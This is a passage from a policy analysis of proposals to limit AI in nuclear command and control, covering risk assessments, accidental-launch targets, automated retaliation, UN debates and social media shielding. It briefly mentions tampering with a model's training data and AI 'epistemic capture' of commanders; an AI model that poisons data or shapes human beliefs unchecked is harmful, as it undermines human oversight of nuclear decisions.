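Shanahan argued in September 2025 that large language models were "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He wanted US leaders, at a minimum, to require explicit disclosure of any use of generative AI in assessments that inform nuclear options, but he did not call for a general ban.

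Disclosing the use of AI in intelligence summaries would take little effort, and advisers would know when to ask for the original reports. Disclosure would not correct a bad summary, though, and a general label would mean little once most analysts used AI every day. A label would be more useful if it identified the claims that came from a model and the person who had checked them.

Models have improved greatly since Shanahan wrote that assessment, but he is now more worried. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, said in Washington on 11 September that developments over the past year had made the risks worse. He said the most serious risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", speeding up decisions and taking more actions on people's behalf. He also warned of "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious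 than automation bias. If he is right, more accurate models will not remove the problem, because people will check a model less as it becomes more convincing.

AI agents carry out tasks across computer networks with little supervision. Shanahan wants people to set clear rules for what agents must and must not do before any agent works near nuclear systems, if one ever does. He expects the prohibitions to be much harder to enforce than the instructions.

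### A risk assessment before deployment

A government could require each AI tool to pass a test instead of banning particular tools. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a memo by one of its policy fellows, proposes a common standard for AI in US NC3 and in the upkeep of the nuclear stockpile. Defence policy officials, US Strategic Command, the research agency DARPA and the agency responsible for nuclear warheads would write the standard. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it.

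The assessment would cover three kinds of failure:

- **False output.** Testers would measure how often a model invents information, using data like those it would meet in service, which may be highly secret.
- **Poor supervision.** Operators would work with the system in conditions close to real ones, including when they were tired, distracted or under pressure.
- **Attack.** Specialists would try to deceive or break into the system, and would watch how both the software and its operators responded.

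The memo also recommends that DARPA and the AI office join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the defence and energy departments' work on the arsenal. The council would then hear about AI risks while it was still deciding what to build.

Tests on tired operators would be especially valuable, because a system that performs well by itself can still mislead the people who use it. The tests would require time, secret data, and some of the few people who understand both AI and nuclear operations. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable said that policymakers often know too little about current models to write precise rules, while AI developers know too little about nuclear operations to foresee how their systems would behave. The proposed arrangement also creates a conflict of interest, because Strategic Command would help judge software it wants to use.

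### A ceiling on the risk of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan suggest that states first agree on a general goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war, and then on a measurable target, such as a risk of accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 per year. Each state could choose its own mix of people and software as long as the whole system met the target.

The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. Early US rules required particular safety features without calculating how likely each accident was. A 1975 study began to estimate those probabilities, and by 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a large release of radioactive material per year of reactor operation. The commission explains this style of regulation with the example of a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, which leaves the skydiver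 to choose between a ripcord and an automatic device.

To estimate the risk, analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram of what could follow from an initial fault. In an invented example, software reports a nonexistent attack once every ten years. Automatic checks fail to correct the error 1 time in 1,000, officers then miss the error 1 time in 100, and a leader who receives the false report orders a launch 1 time in 10. Multiplying these figures gives a launch risk of 1 in 10,000,000 per year, which equals the ceiling. A full assessment would add the risks from every other fault that could start such a sequence.

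The calculation is very sensitive to shared errors. If the officers saw only the output of the same software and missed half the false reports, the risk would rise to 1 in 200,000, or 50 times the ceiling. Both arrangements would satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop, since officers review the warning in each.

Nobody can confirm from experience that the yearly risk of an accidental launch is as low as 1 in 10,000,000. The nuclear-armed states have gone a few hundred country-years between them without one, and that record fits a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 almost as well. Analysts would have to rely on estimates for each step, including how a frightened leader behaves. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method is weak on human and organisational failures, so they would keep layers of backup.

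They also accept that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, or may decide that even the lowest achievable figure is too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a pledge of human control guarantees. The event tree may be more useful than the final number, because building it requires a government to identify each safeguard and ask whether the same fault could defeat several of them.

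### Reviews, records and a way back to manual work

A system that passes its first test can become dangerous later, when engineers update it or officers begin to use it differently. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct a new generation of fail-safe reviews, in which it examines its own forces and command systems for weaknesses that could lead to unauthorised or mistaken use. A country can do this without a treaty or showing the results to a rival.

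Kimball would also require military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and on their precautions, and would have independent auditors check that they followed best practice. Auditors would need records of a system's input and output and of what the operator did next. Those records would help investigators after a false alarm, but they would also be a valuable target for spies.

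Shanahan wants people to be able to intervene quickly when a system starts to behave unexpectedly. For a warning centre, this means officers must be able to switch the software off and assess the sensor readings themselves. They would need regular practice, older displays in working order and enough colleagues on duty to do this by hand. A military that adopts AI to reduce staffing may be reluctant to keep paying for these preparations. Without them, officers who distrusted the software in a crisis would have no alternative.

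### Pledges not to attack another state's NC3

AI gives attackers new ways into a command system. The Federation of American Scientists memo warns that someone could tamper with a model's training data or code, and that the interference could spread unnoticed in large, opaque models. A state that discovered an intrusion into its warning network might think a nuclear strike was about to follow.

Two nuclear-armed states could promise to keep cyber operations out of each other's NC3. Roc Iore argued for an agreement in *Attacking the Brain: Why NC3 Needs a Treaty*, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published in September 2025. Each government would order its military and intelligence services to leave the other side's warning and launch networks alone. Both would benefit, because neither wants a nuclear-armed opponent to lose sight of what is happening.

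A state that pledged not to intrude on an enemy's nuclear systems would give up the chance to disable the enemy's missiles before launch in a war, an option some planners may value. It might also have to give up useful spying. The victim of an intrusion often cannot tell whether the intruder came to spy or to sabotage, so a pledge that allowed espionage would leave much of the danger in place.

Kimball also warns that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. An attack on a network used for conventional war could then look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal. States could exchange lists of networks that were off limits, but an attacker could use those lists to find targets. Su and colleagues add that AI-enabled weapons may let even states without nuclear weapons disrupt an adversary's forces, so a pledge among the nuclear powers would leave out some possible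 attackers.

### More time to decide

Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, including launch under attack, and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. These changes would reduce the danger from a false warning whatever its cause, so a government would not have to define AI or find every place where software affects a warning.

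Extra time allows independent evidence to arrive. In the two-sensor example, officers facing a 16% chance of attack could look for a third source that did not use the shared software. If their leaders waited long enough, they would learn whether anything had exploded. A speaker at the federation's roundtable similarly argued that slower diplomatic exchanges through human channels can help calm a crisis.

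AI could give leaders more time by detecting threats earlier, but they would benefit only if the state used the extra minutes to check warnings rather than simply planning to respond faster. The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy of January 2026 presents AI adoption as a race. Shanahan judges that the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

A state that gave up prompt launch would depend more on submarines and mobile launchers to retaliate, and AI may make those forces easier to find. Su and colleagues warn that a state worried about the survival of these forces might adopt launch on warning to preserve its ability to retaliate. Giving up prompt launch is therefore harder for a state that expects AI to expose its forces than for one that is confident its submarines will stay hidden.

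### Shared definitions and exchanges of information

The disagreement over terms includes "NC3" as well as "human control". Su and colleagues found that Chinese usage of "NC3" refers mainly to the software and applications in command systems, while the US term also covers the infrastructure for monitoring, planning, making decisions and directing forces. A promise about "AI in NC3" could therefore cover much more in the US than in China.

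The SIPRI paper recommends that nuclear-armed states clarify which actions need human oversight and identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising. It proposes modest goals that states could reach soon, supported by principles on accountability, safety and reliability testing. Governments could discuss these directly with each other or at existing meetings on military AI and disarmament.

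The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* suggests that states start by voluntarily sharing their principles for human control with one another. They would also notify one another of exercises involving autonomous systems and set up procedures for communicating about AI incidents. In IST's survey, 72% of the nuclear experts wanted confidence-building measures on AI, such as sharing information about its integration with NC3.

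Talks and notifications cost little compared with duplicate warning systems, but governments may hesitate to describe their software in enough detail to reassure anyone. An agreed glossary would give states a basis for stricter rules later, though it would not stop a false alarm. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is fairly hopeful about cooperation. It suggests that agreements may be easier to reach on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field, and announces a project to find measures that Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept.

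### The Firebreaks project

The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are preparing more detailed proposals in a project called Firebreaks, funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes earlier recommendations as "tentative and scattershot", which it attributes partly to military AI being new and nuclear operations being secret.

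The partners plan to bring together specialists on AI and nuclear operations to write a list of specific policy options. They will then test these for the United States, including through tabletop exercises in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. Finally, they will ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the same measures would work there, since a safeguard designed around the US president and US warning systems may not suit a country with a different chain of command.

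Kimball's July 2026 speech drew on the project's research. Besides the limits on warning and targeting software, he called for automated "firebreaks" inside command systems, which would block any action leading to nuclear use or escalation unless a human approved it. He also proposed that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts, which could discuss further limits.

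An automated firebreak would need careful design to satisfy the "always/never" rule. A firebreak that blocked a real order would reduce confidence in the deterrent, and engineers might then add a bypass. The firebreak would also have to recognise escalation, which is much harder to specify than a launch command.

In September, Shanahan hoped that the coming meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would begin to turn the Biden-Xi principle into concrete measures to reduce risk. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement he described extends the principle beyond nuclear weapons but does not settle what software may do before a human decides.

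### Where nuclear command ends

A practical objection to any limit on particular software is that the same program can have nuclear and non-nuclear uses. A program that finds vehicles in satellite images can track tanks, relief convoys or mobile nuclear missiles, and its developers may not know which use will matter in a crisis. Shanahan writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that a "staggering number" of others feed into the nuclear enterprise or could connect to it. The line between nuclear and other systems is even less clear in some other countries. A rule for NC3 alone would miss much of the information that reaches a leader, but extending it to everything that might affect a nuclear decision could cover most military software.

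One option is to regulate how a system is used rather than the system itself. The military could use an image-recognition program freely for conventional operations, but would have to disclose and check its output before relying on it in a nuclear assessment. This would avoid having to classify entire systems as permitted or restricted. It would work only if analysts could trace where their information came from, and Shanahan worries that they often cannot.

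Shanahan wants military and intelligence leaders to first study how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions, from the most likely routes to the most dangerous, and to share the results with senior civilians and officers. Some uses might need safeguards, and others an outright ban. The studies would need constant updating, and he admits that no current model or simulation can represent the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis.

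In theory, Saltini and Pan's ceiling on the risk of an accidental launch avoids the need to define which systems are nuclear, because it counts the risk wherever the fault begins. In practice, analysts would still have to decide which systems to include in their event trees, and could easily leave out one that turned out to matter. Giving the president more time to decide depends least on that definition, because a president who can wait for independent evidence has some protection even against an error in software that nobody thought of as nuclear.

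## The case against new limits on automation

Limits on nuclear software can lead to duplicate systems, slower planning and missed attacks. Opponents also argue that AI can prevent mistakes, that deterrence may need an automatic response, and that the UN should not write the rules. Some also argue that automation makes nuclear threats more convincing, although the researchers who tested this idea regard it as a danger. These arguments apply to very different uses of software, so a government can accept one and reject the rest.

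### Software that prevents mistakes

People make errors in nuclear operations, and software could catch some of them. On 3 June 1980, officers took 32 minutes to end the threat assessment conference. A program that compared the displays with the sensor readings could have flagged the mismatch within seconds, perhaps before the bomber crews started their engines.

Better software could also reduce false alarms. In the earlier example of two sensors, halving the satellites' false alarm rate would raise the chance that a satellite alarm was real from 9% to about 17%. If the radar improved as much and the two systems' errors stayed independent, both would give a false alarm at once on two or three of every 10 million occasions, instead of ten.

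The commander of US Strategic Command has called AI "now integral" to the mission, so the command evidently finds it useful. This does not show that AI has made mistaken warnings less likely, and states keep secret the error rates that could settle the question.

Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, makes a more detailed case. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the risk depends on the particular use of AI. He regards machine learning, in which a program learns from data instead of following explicit instructions, as just another way to program a computer. It could therefore appear anywhere in the nuclear enterprise that has computers. An officer whose word processor finishes a half-typed phrase is already using AI, and nobody objects. At the other extreme, Lin considers it absurd to let AI decide on a launch. Most serious proposals fall somewhere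 between, and he gives six conditions that make a use less risky:

- a mistake would do little harm
- businesses are already developing something similar
- people have enough time to review the output
- testers can compare the output with a clear right answer
- the rest of the system still works if the AI fails
- some independent mechanism can limit the damage from the worst failures.

The conditions measure different things, so Lin does not combine them into a score. The more of them a use meets, the stronger the case for it. Applying them to some of the uses he discusses gives roughly these results:

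| Use of AI | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting when missile parts will fail | Low stakes, commercial experience, clear results | Little, if engineers keep inspecting the parts |
| Planning a cruise missile's route before a conflict | Time to review, measurable results | High stakes if planners miss an error |
| Merging sensor data during an alarm | Officers can keep a separate display of the original readings | High stakes, minutes to review, no real nuclear attacks to test against |
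| Recommending a response to an attack | A leader can reject the advice | High stakes, little time, no clear right answer |

AI could also strengthen human control. The US military continuously evaluates the people who work with nuclear weapons, checking their finances, drug use, security violations and other possible signs of unreliability. Lin suggests that software could search this information and flag concerns for a person to review. It could also help identify authorised staff, for example by the way they walk. Both uses would help prevent unauthorised launches, and a ban on all AI in nuclear systems would rule them out.

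Better warning is harder to guarantee because it depends on where the software gets its data. Lin thinks an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack of November 1979 for a real one, since a realistic exercise imitates every reading an attack would produce. But the satellites and radars had picked up nothing, so software connected directly to them could have detected the mismatch, as some officers did. Software that received its data after the simulation had entered the system would probably have repeated the error.

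A state's weapons and war plans also affect how much harm an error could do. Lin points out that a country without vulnerable silo-based missiles would face less danger from a false alarm, though he takes no position on whether to give them up. This part of his argument supports giving leaders more time as much as it supports better software.

Lin's case is stronger for maintenance and security than for warning. He does not defend automated launch, and he agrees with the critics that existing pledges of human control "do not go far enough".

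He disagrees with supporters of new limits mainly over treaties. He thinks states are very unlikely to reach acceptable agreements on nuclear uses of AI, because inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is running. He would instead rely on each state to restrain itself. That is a reason not to wait for an international agreement, but it is not an argument against a government limiting its own systems.

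### An automatic response if the leaders are dead

In a surprise attack, the US president might die before giving an order, and an enemy might strike first if it expected to kill everyone with the authority to retaliate. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needed its own "dead hand", a popular name for the Soviet Perimeter system. They have made the case twice in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the proposed system's purpose as deterring nuclear attacks on Washington.

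An attacker gains much less by killing a president if retaliation is automatic. An automatic system might also make a crisis safer, because a president who was sure of retaliation would have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Designers could also make the system wait for nuclear explosions, which are harder to misidentify than a distant missile launch. The Soviet Perimeter system used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect them.

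Schwartz and Horowitz, two American political scientists, reply that a government could use the same technology for aggression. Perimeter was defensive, but a state could invade a neighbour and then threaten an automatic nuclear attack on anyone who intervened. They also warn that automated launch could increase the risk of nuclear use and lead rivals to arm against each other. Lin wrote in 2025 that "no serious proposal has emerged" to entrust the launch decision to a computer, so he either did not consider Lowther and McGiffin's idea serious or did not think it went that far.

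States can also ensure retaliation without automating it, for example by delegating launch authority. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave others authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances. An officer might use that authority wrongly. An automatic system would avoid that risk, but its sensors or software could be faulty, and it might not recognise a situation its designers had not foreseen.

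Submarines further weaken the case for automation. Those at sea would probably survive an attack on the leadership, so the United States could retaliate hours or days later if someone with authority was still alive and could contact them. It would therefore need protected successors and communications more than a faster decision. This argument would be less convincing if AI made submarines easy to find, which Lin considers possible.

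An automatic system would also carry some risk of a false launch every year it was switched on. It would prevent a war only if an enemy was otherwise willing to attack and believed it could defeat every human backup. If the system reduced the yearly chance of such an attack by 1 in 100,000 but had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of launching by mistake, it would make nuclear war more likely overall. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones with confidence, but supporters of the system need to explain why it would reduce the chance of an attack by more than it added in risk of a mistaken launch.

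Lowther and McGiffin's argument applies directly to limits on automating launch, since a fully automatic American system would break the US promise to keep a human in the loop "in all cases". It does not justify relaxing limits on warning software, because a machine that can fire by itself needs even more reliable information than a president who can ask questions.

### Government objections to UN rules

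France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), which also spoke for Britain and the United States, objected that the UN resolution on human control did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The three governments gave no other reason for opposing this resolution, and they repeated their 2022 promise of human control. None of the governments that opposed the resolution defended automated launch.

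Their statement is dated 31 October. On 30 October, Mexico told the First Committee that the vote would take place the next morning. The committee therefore probably approved the nuclear resolution on 31 October, not 6 November as Klare reports.

The objection has some basis, since the UN General Assembly mentioned possible benefits for nuclear disarmament, such as better verification, but not the possibility of more accurate warnings. Australia supported the resolution despite making a similar complaint, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate wanted the text to say more about the opportunities AI might offer, but valued its demands for human control and openness about nuclear policy. Concern about balance therefore does not fully explain a vote against the text.

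The United States gave a broader reason for opposing the separate resolution on military AI in general. In its *Explanation of vote*, the American delegation warned that the text could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over AI and American forces. It said trying to decide the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The same reasoning might explain the American vote on the nuclear resolution, but the joint statement with France and Britain did not mention it.

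The nuclear resolution does little by itself to justify that fear. It is not legally binding, and Mexico told the committee that the resolution created no new process or mechanism and had no budgetary cost. The American objection makes more sense if the US government expects one UN resolution to lead to stricter ones. The US delegation welcomed discussions outside the UN, so its position still allows an agreement with China or among the nuclear powers.

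Russia's delegate told the committee that the nuclear resolution was premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. He said states should discuss AI in nuclear command as part of the wider strategic balance, and that the discussion belonged mainly to states with nuclear weapons. A week later, Russia objected to the general resolution, arguing in part that it exaggerated the risks of AI and that AI could reduce errors and miscalculation, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

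Russia has a point about definitions, but its own position is also vague. In its paper on military AI for the UN secretary-general, it rejected "meaningful human control" and similar terms, saying they only politicised the discussion. It wanted each state to choose its own forms of control, which could include reliable engineering, realistic testing, and limits on a weapon's targets or time in operation.

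The paper also calls for a human operator "or the upper-level control system" to be able to intervene. A state could use that wording to claim human control over a weapon that another machine supervised. However, Russia wrote the paper about weapons in general and made a separate statement about its nuclear forces in 2026.

These objections concern who should write the rules and how. They do not show that limiting launch or warning software would make nuclear war more likely. A national law would avoid most of them, as would an agreement among nuclear-armed states that set its own definitions. But the objections reduce what the UN can achieve. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers weakened an agreement on autonomous weapons that November. The agreement left open whether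 future measures would be legally binding.

### Automation and the credibility of threats

A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out could bring devastating retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated a way around this problem with two mountaineers who are roped together, one of whom wants something from the other. It would be absurd for that climber to threaten to jump, since both would die. But if that climber moves closer to the edge, an accident becomes more likely, and the other may give in.

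Automation could have a similar effect. A leader can always back down, but a computer set to launch under certain conditions would launch even if the attack no longer made sense. A leader who hands over the decision gives up some of the freedom to retreat, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

Suppose a government would accept up to a 2% risk of nuclear war to defend an ally. If it sees a 1% chance that an enemy leader would carry out a nuclear threat, it will help the ally. If automation raises that chance to 10%, the added danger will keep it out. But if the government misjudges the risk and intervenes anyway, nuclear war is ten times as likely as it would have been without the automation.

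Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments, one with British members of Parliament and two with representative samples of the British public. They registered the experiments in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to choose a hypothesis after seeing the results. The participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned Britain and other NATO countries not to take certain military actions to help. The researchers randomly varied the threat:

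- an ambiguous warning that did not explicitly threaten nuclear use
- an explicit nuclear threat without automation
- an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out.

Schwartz and Horowitz measured credibility by how likely participants thought Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed its red line, and effectiveness by whether participants were willing to give in. Both kinds of explicit threat were more credible and more effective than the ambiguous warning. Automation added to the effect of an explicit threat on some measures in all three experiments, but they call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent" and limit it to certain circumstances.

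*Delegating Destruction* was published in January 2026. In a War on the Rocks article, the same researchers wrote more simply that automation made the threats more credible and made people more willing to back down. The study's more cautious wording better reflects the strength of the evidence.

The threats also had drawbacks for the country making them. Compared with the ambiguous warning, an automated threat made members of the public see Russia as more dangerous, support military spending more, and support nuclear disarmament less. The public thought accidental nuclear use was more likely with an automated threat than with an explicit threat without automation, but the members of Parliament did not. Fear of an accident might discourage a government from building such a system, or it might make the threat more frightening to others.

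An experiment is useful here because no state has ever used a fully automated nuclear threat to coerce another. Including members of Parliament also makes the results more relevant than those of a survey of the public alone. But participants answered questions about an imagined crisis, without intelligence briefings, allies to consult or responsibility for what followed, so a real government might behave differently.

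A threatened government would also have to decide whether the automated system was real. Participants in the experiment knew from the scenario how Russia would carry out its threat. In a real crisis, Russia could announce that a computer had control and secretly keep a way to stop it. Other governments would have trouble checking, for the same reason that Lin thinks they could not verify a treaty on nuclear AI. Automation might add little credibility to a threat that nobody could verify, unless the state making it demonstrated the system or had already shown that it was willing to take extreme risks.

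Schwartz and Horowitz argue that governments should prepare for rivals who might adopt automated nuclear launch to gain leverage. They do not recommend adopting it, and they warn that it could increase the risk of nuclear war. Their findings concern the launch decision and are not an argument for AI in warning systems.

If these experimental findings hold in practice, they strengthen the case for a mutual ban on automated launch. One state might gain an advantage by automating its threats, but its rival could do the same, and both would then be in more danger than under a ban. A government that hoped to use such a threat would have the least reason to accept a ban, and it might break a pledge made in calmer times.

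## Proposals to protect nuclear decisions from social media

Even with limits on nuclear software, a president could read an alarming post, or a crowd could demand revenge for an attack that never happened. Some researchers want governments to shield their own decision-makers from social media. Others want to regulate the platforms, or want states to agree not to use social media against each other's nuclear forces.

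Most of these proposals date from the years after the United States and North Korea exchanged public nuclear threats in 2017. That October, the US-based Stanley Foundation brought together specialists in nuclear policy, psychology and the media. Their discussion, summarised in *Three Tweets to Midnight*, produced more questions than recommendations, including whether governments should try to manage social media in a crisis at all. Technology for Global Security's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2019) describes a workshop held a year later, where participants imagined four nuclear crises and looked for "circuit breakers", ways to stop false or inflammatory posts from affecting a warning or a decision.

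AI has since made the problem harder. Herbert Lin argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* that language models can produce enormous volumes of misleading content. They also require little expertise, so many more people could try to mislead a government.

Social media could influence a nuclear decision through the leader's own feed, public pressure, open-source intelligence, or a foreign government's misreading of a post. The table shows which of these influences each measure could reduce, and which nuclear-armed states are publicly known to have adopted it by late 2026. Some governments may have secret rules.

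| Measure | Routes it could narrow | Known adoption by nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude public feeds from warning centres, or label and delay them | Open-source intelligence | None |
| Staff who check posts for a leader | Leader's feed, open-source intelligence | None |
| Consent of a second official before a launch | Leader's feed, public pressure | India and Pakistan have councils |
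| Rules for officials' devices and posts | Leader's feed, foreign misreading | US Strategic Command, for its own accounts |
| Quick official rebuttals | Public pressure, foreign misreading | United States and India, in particular cases |
| Training with simulated floods of posts | Leader's feed, open-source intelligence | None for nuclear staff |
| Private channels to disown false posts | Foreign misreading | Hotlines exist, but no known procedure for posts |
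| Crisis duties for platforms | Public pressure, leader's feed | France, through EU law |
| Labels on synthetic media | All four, weakly | China; EU rules also cover France |
| Emergency contacts with platforms | Public pressure, open-source intelligence | None specifically for nuclear crises |
| Orders to block accounts | Public pressure | India, in May 2025 |
| Ban on disinformation aimed at nuclear command | Leader's feed, open-source intelligence, foreign misreading | None |
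| Ban on nuclear threats by post | Public pressure, foreign misreading | None specific to social media |

### Insulation inside government

A government can protect its own decisions from social media without taking new power over its citizens. Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke (2020), in *What Can Be Done to Minimize the Effects of the Global Information Ecosystem*, argue that protecting senior decision-makers may be more practical than shielding the whole population, which would bring accusations of partisanship in many democracies. They warn that an unverified claim can now reach a leader in the last minutes before a decision.

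Protections could start in warning centres. Technology for Global Security reported in 2019 that Twitter feeds appeared on the monitors of US Strategic Command's battle deck, next to images of missile paths. Outsiders did not know what part the feeds played in assessing threats. The workshop's premise was that no commander would launch because of posts alone, though its organisers admitted this might be wrong. They were more concerned that posts could tip an uncertain assessment from "no attack underway" to "possible attack".

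A state could ban public social media feeds from its warning centres, or label them as unverified and withhold them until officers had assessed the sensor readings. Either rule would do little harm to US missile warning, because US satellites and radars detect missiles directly. North Korea has no long-range sensors, so its first news of approaching bombers might come from social media, and a ban could leave it with no warning.

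Controlling what a leader reads on a phone is harder than limiting automation. Trinkunas and colleagues propose information assessment teams that understand propagandists' methods and the psychological effects of social media. The teams would explain the context of new posts and help leaders keep some distance from their own feeds. A government could also require a team to find independent confirmation of a post before anyone used it in a discussion of nuclear forces. The team would have to be available day and night and have enough authority to contradict a leader who wanted to believe a post.

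Forged calls require a similar check. The Lowy Institute describes an attempt to get information from officials by imitating the voice of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio. An official who received such a call could hang up and call back on a number already known to be genuine.

Trinkunas and colleagues also want more than one person to approve the use of nuclear weapons, because people differ in how impulsive they are and how easily propaganda influences them. They cite a proposal by Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman for the United States. Before a president could start a nuclear strike, the secretary of defence would have to certify that it was militarily necessary and the attorney general that it was legal. This would help prevent rash decisions, whatever their cause, but it would take time if missiles were already on their way. India and Pakistan assign nuclear decisions to councils, at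 least officially.

Parts of the US government already have rules for what officials post. On 31 December 2018, US Strategic Command joked on Twitter that it was "ready to drop something much, much bigger" than the New Year's ball in Times Square. It deleted the post after heavy criticism. Williams and Drew report in *Escalation by Tweet* (King's College London, 2020) that the command has since developed detailed policies, including a warning that readers may misinterpret posts because they cannot hear a tone of voice. But those policies do not bind the president, whose posts matter most.

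### Rebuttals, training and private channels

A quick official reply can limit the damage from a false post. When a fake message in September 2017 told American non-combatants to leave South Korea, US Forces Korea soon countered it. A government can also prepare the public in advance. *Foreign Affairs* magazine's *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) describes a forged video from 2022 in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. Ukraine's government had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear, and Zelensky replied with a video of his own the same day.

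Rebuttals do not always work, and Jablanski and colleagues warn that repeating a false claim to deny it can reinforce it. CSIS's *Part 2: Challenges and Solutions for Combating Nuclear Mis- and Disinformation* cites a study in which some people became more attached to a false belief about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq after reading a correction. Later experiments have mostly failed to reproduce this "backfire effect". Distrust is probably the bigger problem, since trust in the US federal government had fallen back to record lows by 2023. The CSIS article also recommends rewriting official web pages on nuclear policy in plainer language, so that people have somewhere to look before a crisis.

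Participants in the 2018 workshop wanted governments to agree on procedures with news organisations in advance. In their Korean scenario, the governments involved would send a joint fact-finding mission and present its findings together. City emergency officials stressed that different authorities must give consistent information, and one official doubted that a single message could correct a false alarm.

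Training exercises could show whether any of these procedures would work under pressure. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2023), has published a scenario in which forged videos turn Americans against a vaccine. In the scenario, up to a third of the population believes the videos even after investigators trace many of them to the Russian government. In an exercise for nuclear staff, trainers could send hundreds of true and false posts to one group of officers during a mock alarm and none to another. Comparing the groups' assessments would show how much the posts had influenced them.

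Private channels let one government tell another that a post is false or that an official spoke without authority. In all four workshop scenarios, participants relied on direct contact between people the leaders trusted. States have hotlines that could carry such a message, but none is known to have a set procedure for disowning a post. A government might falsely disown a genuine threat, so the other side would still compare the message with what that government's forces were doing.

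### What public sources can correct

Shielding decision-makers from social media could also deprive them of accurate information. Participants in the Stanley roundtable pointed out that phones, commercial satellites and other sensors now let people outside government check official claims. One participant had used live social media reports to estimate the range of a North Korean test missile before it landed. The investigative group Bellingcat has used public material to challenge false accounts of the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 and of chemical attacks in Syria.

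In the workshop's China scenario, a US satellite raises a nuclear alarm by reporting two missile launches from China. The CIA finds no social media posts about them, though millions of people with smartphones live under the reported flight paths. The satellite report may be wrong, or Chinese censors may have removed the posts.

The earlier example of a satellite alarm helps to show how much evidence this silence provides. With no other information, the alarm means a 9% chance of attack. Suppose that people report 90% of real launches on social media, and that false reports of a launch coincide with only 1% of false alarms. The table compares this case with two less favourable ones. In one, news of the alarm leaks or an enemy plants rumours, so posts accompany half of all false alarms. In the other, a government shuts down the internet, so people report only 10% of real launches. All of these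 rates are invented.

| What officers find after a satellite alarm | Chance of attack |
|---|---|
| No information about posts | 9% |
| Posts about a launch, with false reports rare | 90% |
| Posts about a launch, with rumours after half of false alarms | 15% |
| No posts, although people can post freely | 1% |
| No posts during an internet shutdown | 8% |

Public evidence can be very useful, but only if officers know how it came about. Ten thousand posts repeating one rumour are no better evidence than a single report. A lack of public reports is weak evidence against a launch if the government controls the internet, or if the missile may have come from a submarine that nobody could see.

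One possible compromise is to let officers use public evidence to question a warning but not to confirm one. This would protect them against planted reports of an attack, but it would also make them slower to recognise a real attack that their own sensors had partly missed. The rule is therefore better suited to a state that can safely wait than to one that plans to launch under attack.

Experts outside government can help interpret public evidence, but they have trouble keeping up with it. *How nongovernmental entities are tailoring their outreach to address nuclear escalation* (Sherwood and Withorne, 2024) studied nearly 3,000 tweets by 30 Western experts, think tanks and open-source investigators from three periods of heightened nuclear rhetoric during the war in Ukraine. Open-source investigators wrote nearly all of the 30 posts that drew the most engagement. As the amount of information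 grew, fewer people discussed what it might mean, and experts could not check it all as events unfolded.

The Stanley participants thought that national intelligence services gained relatively little from open-source work because their own methods were better. They thought it was more valuable for making it harder for leaders to keep secrets from the public, which might make some leaders more cautious. This suggests that analysts should examine public material over the days of a crisis and pass on what they can confirm. A warning officer has much less chance to distinguish real eyewitness accounts from forgeries in the minutes after an alarm.

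### Crisis rules for platforms

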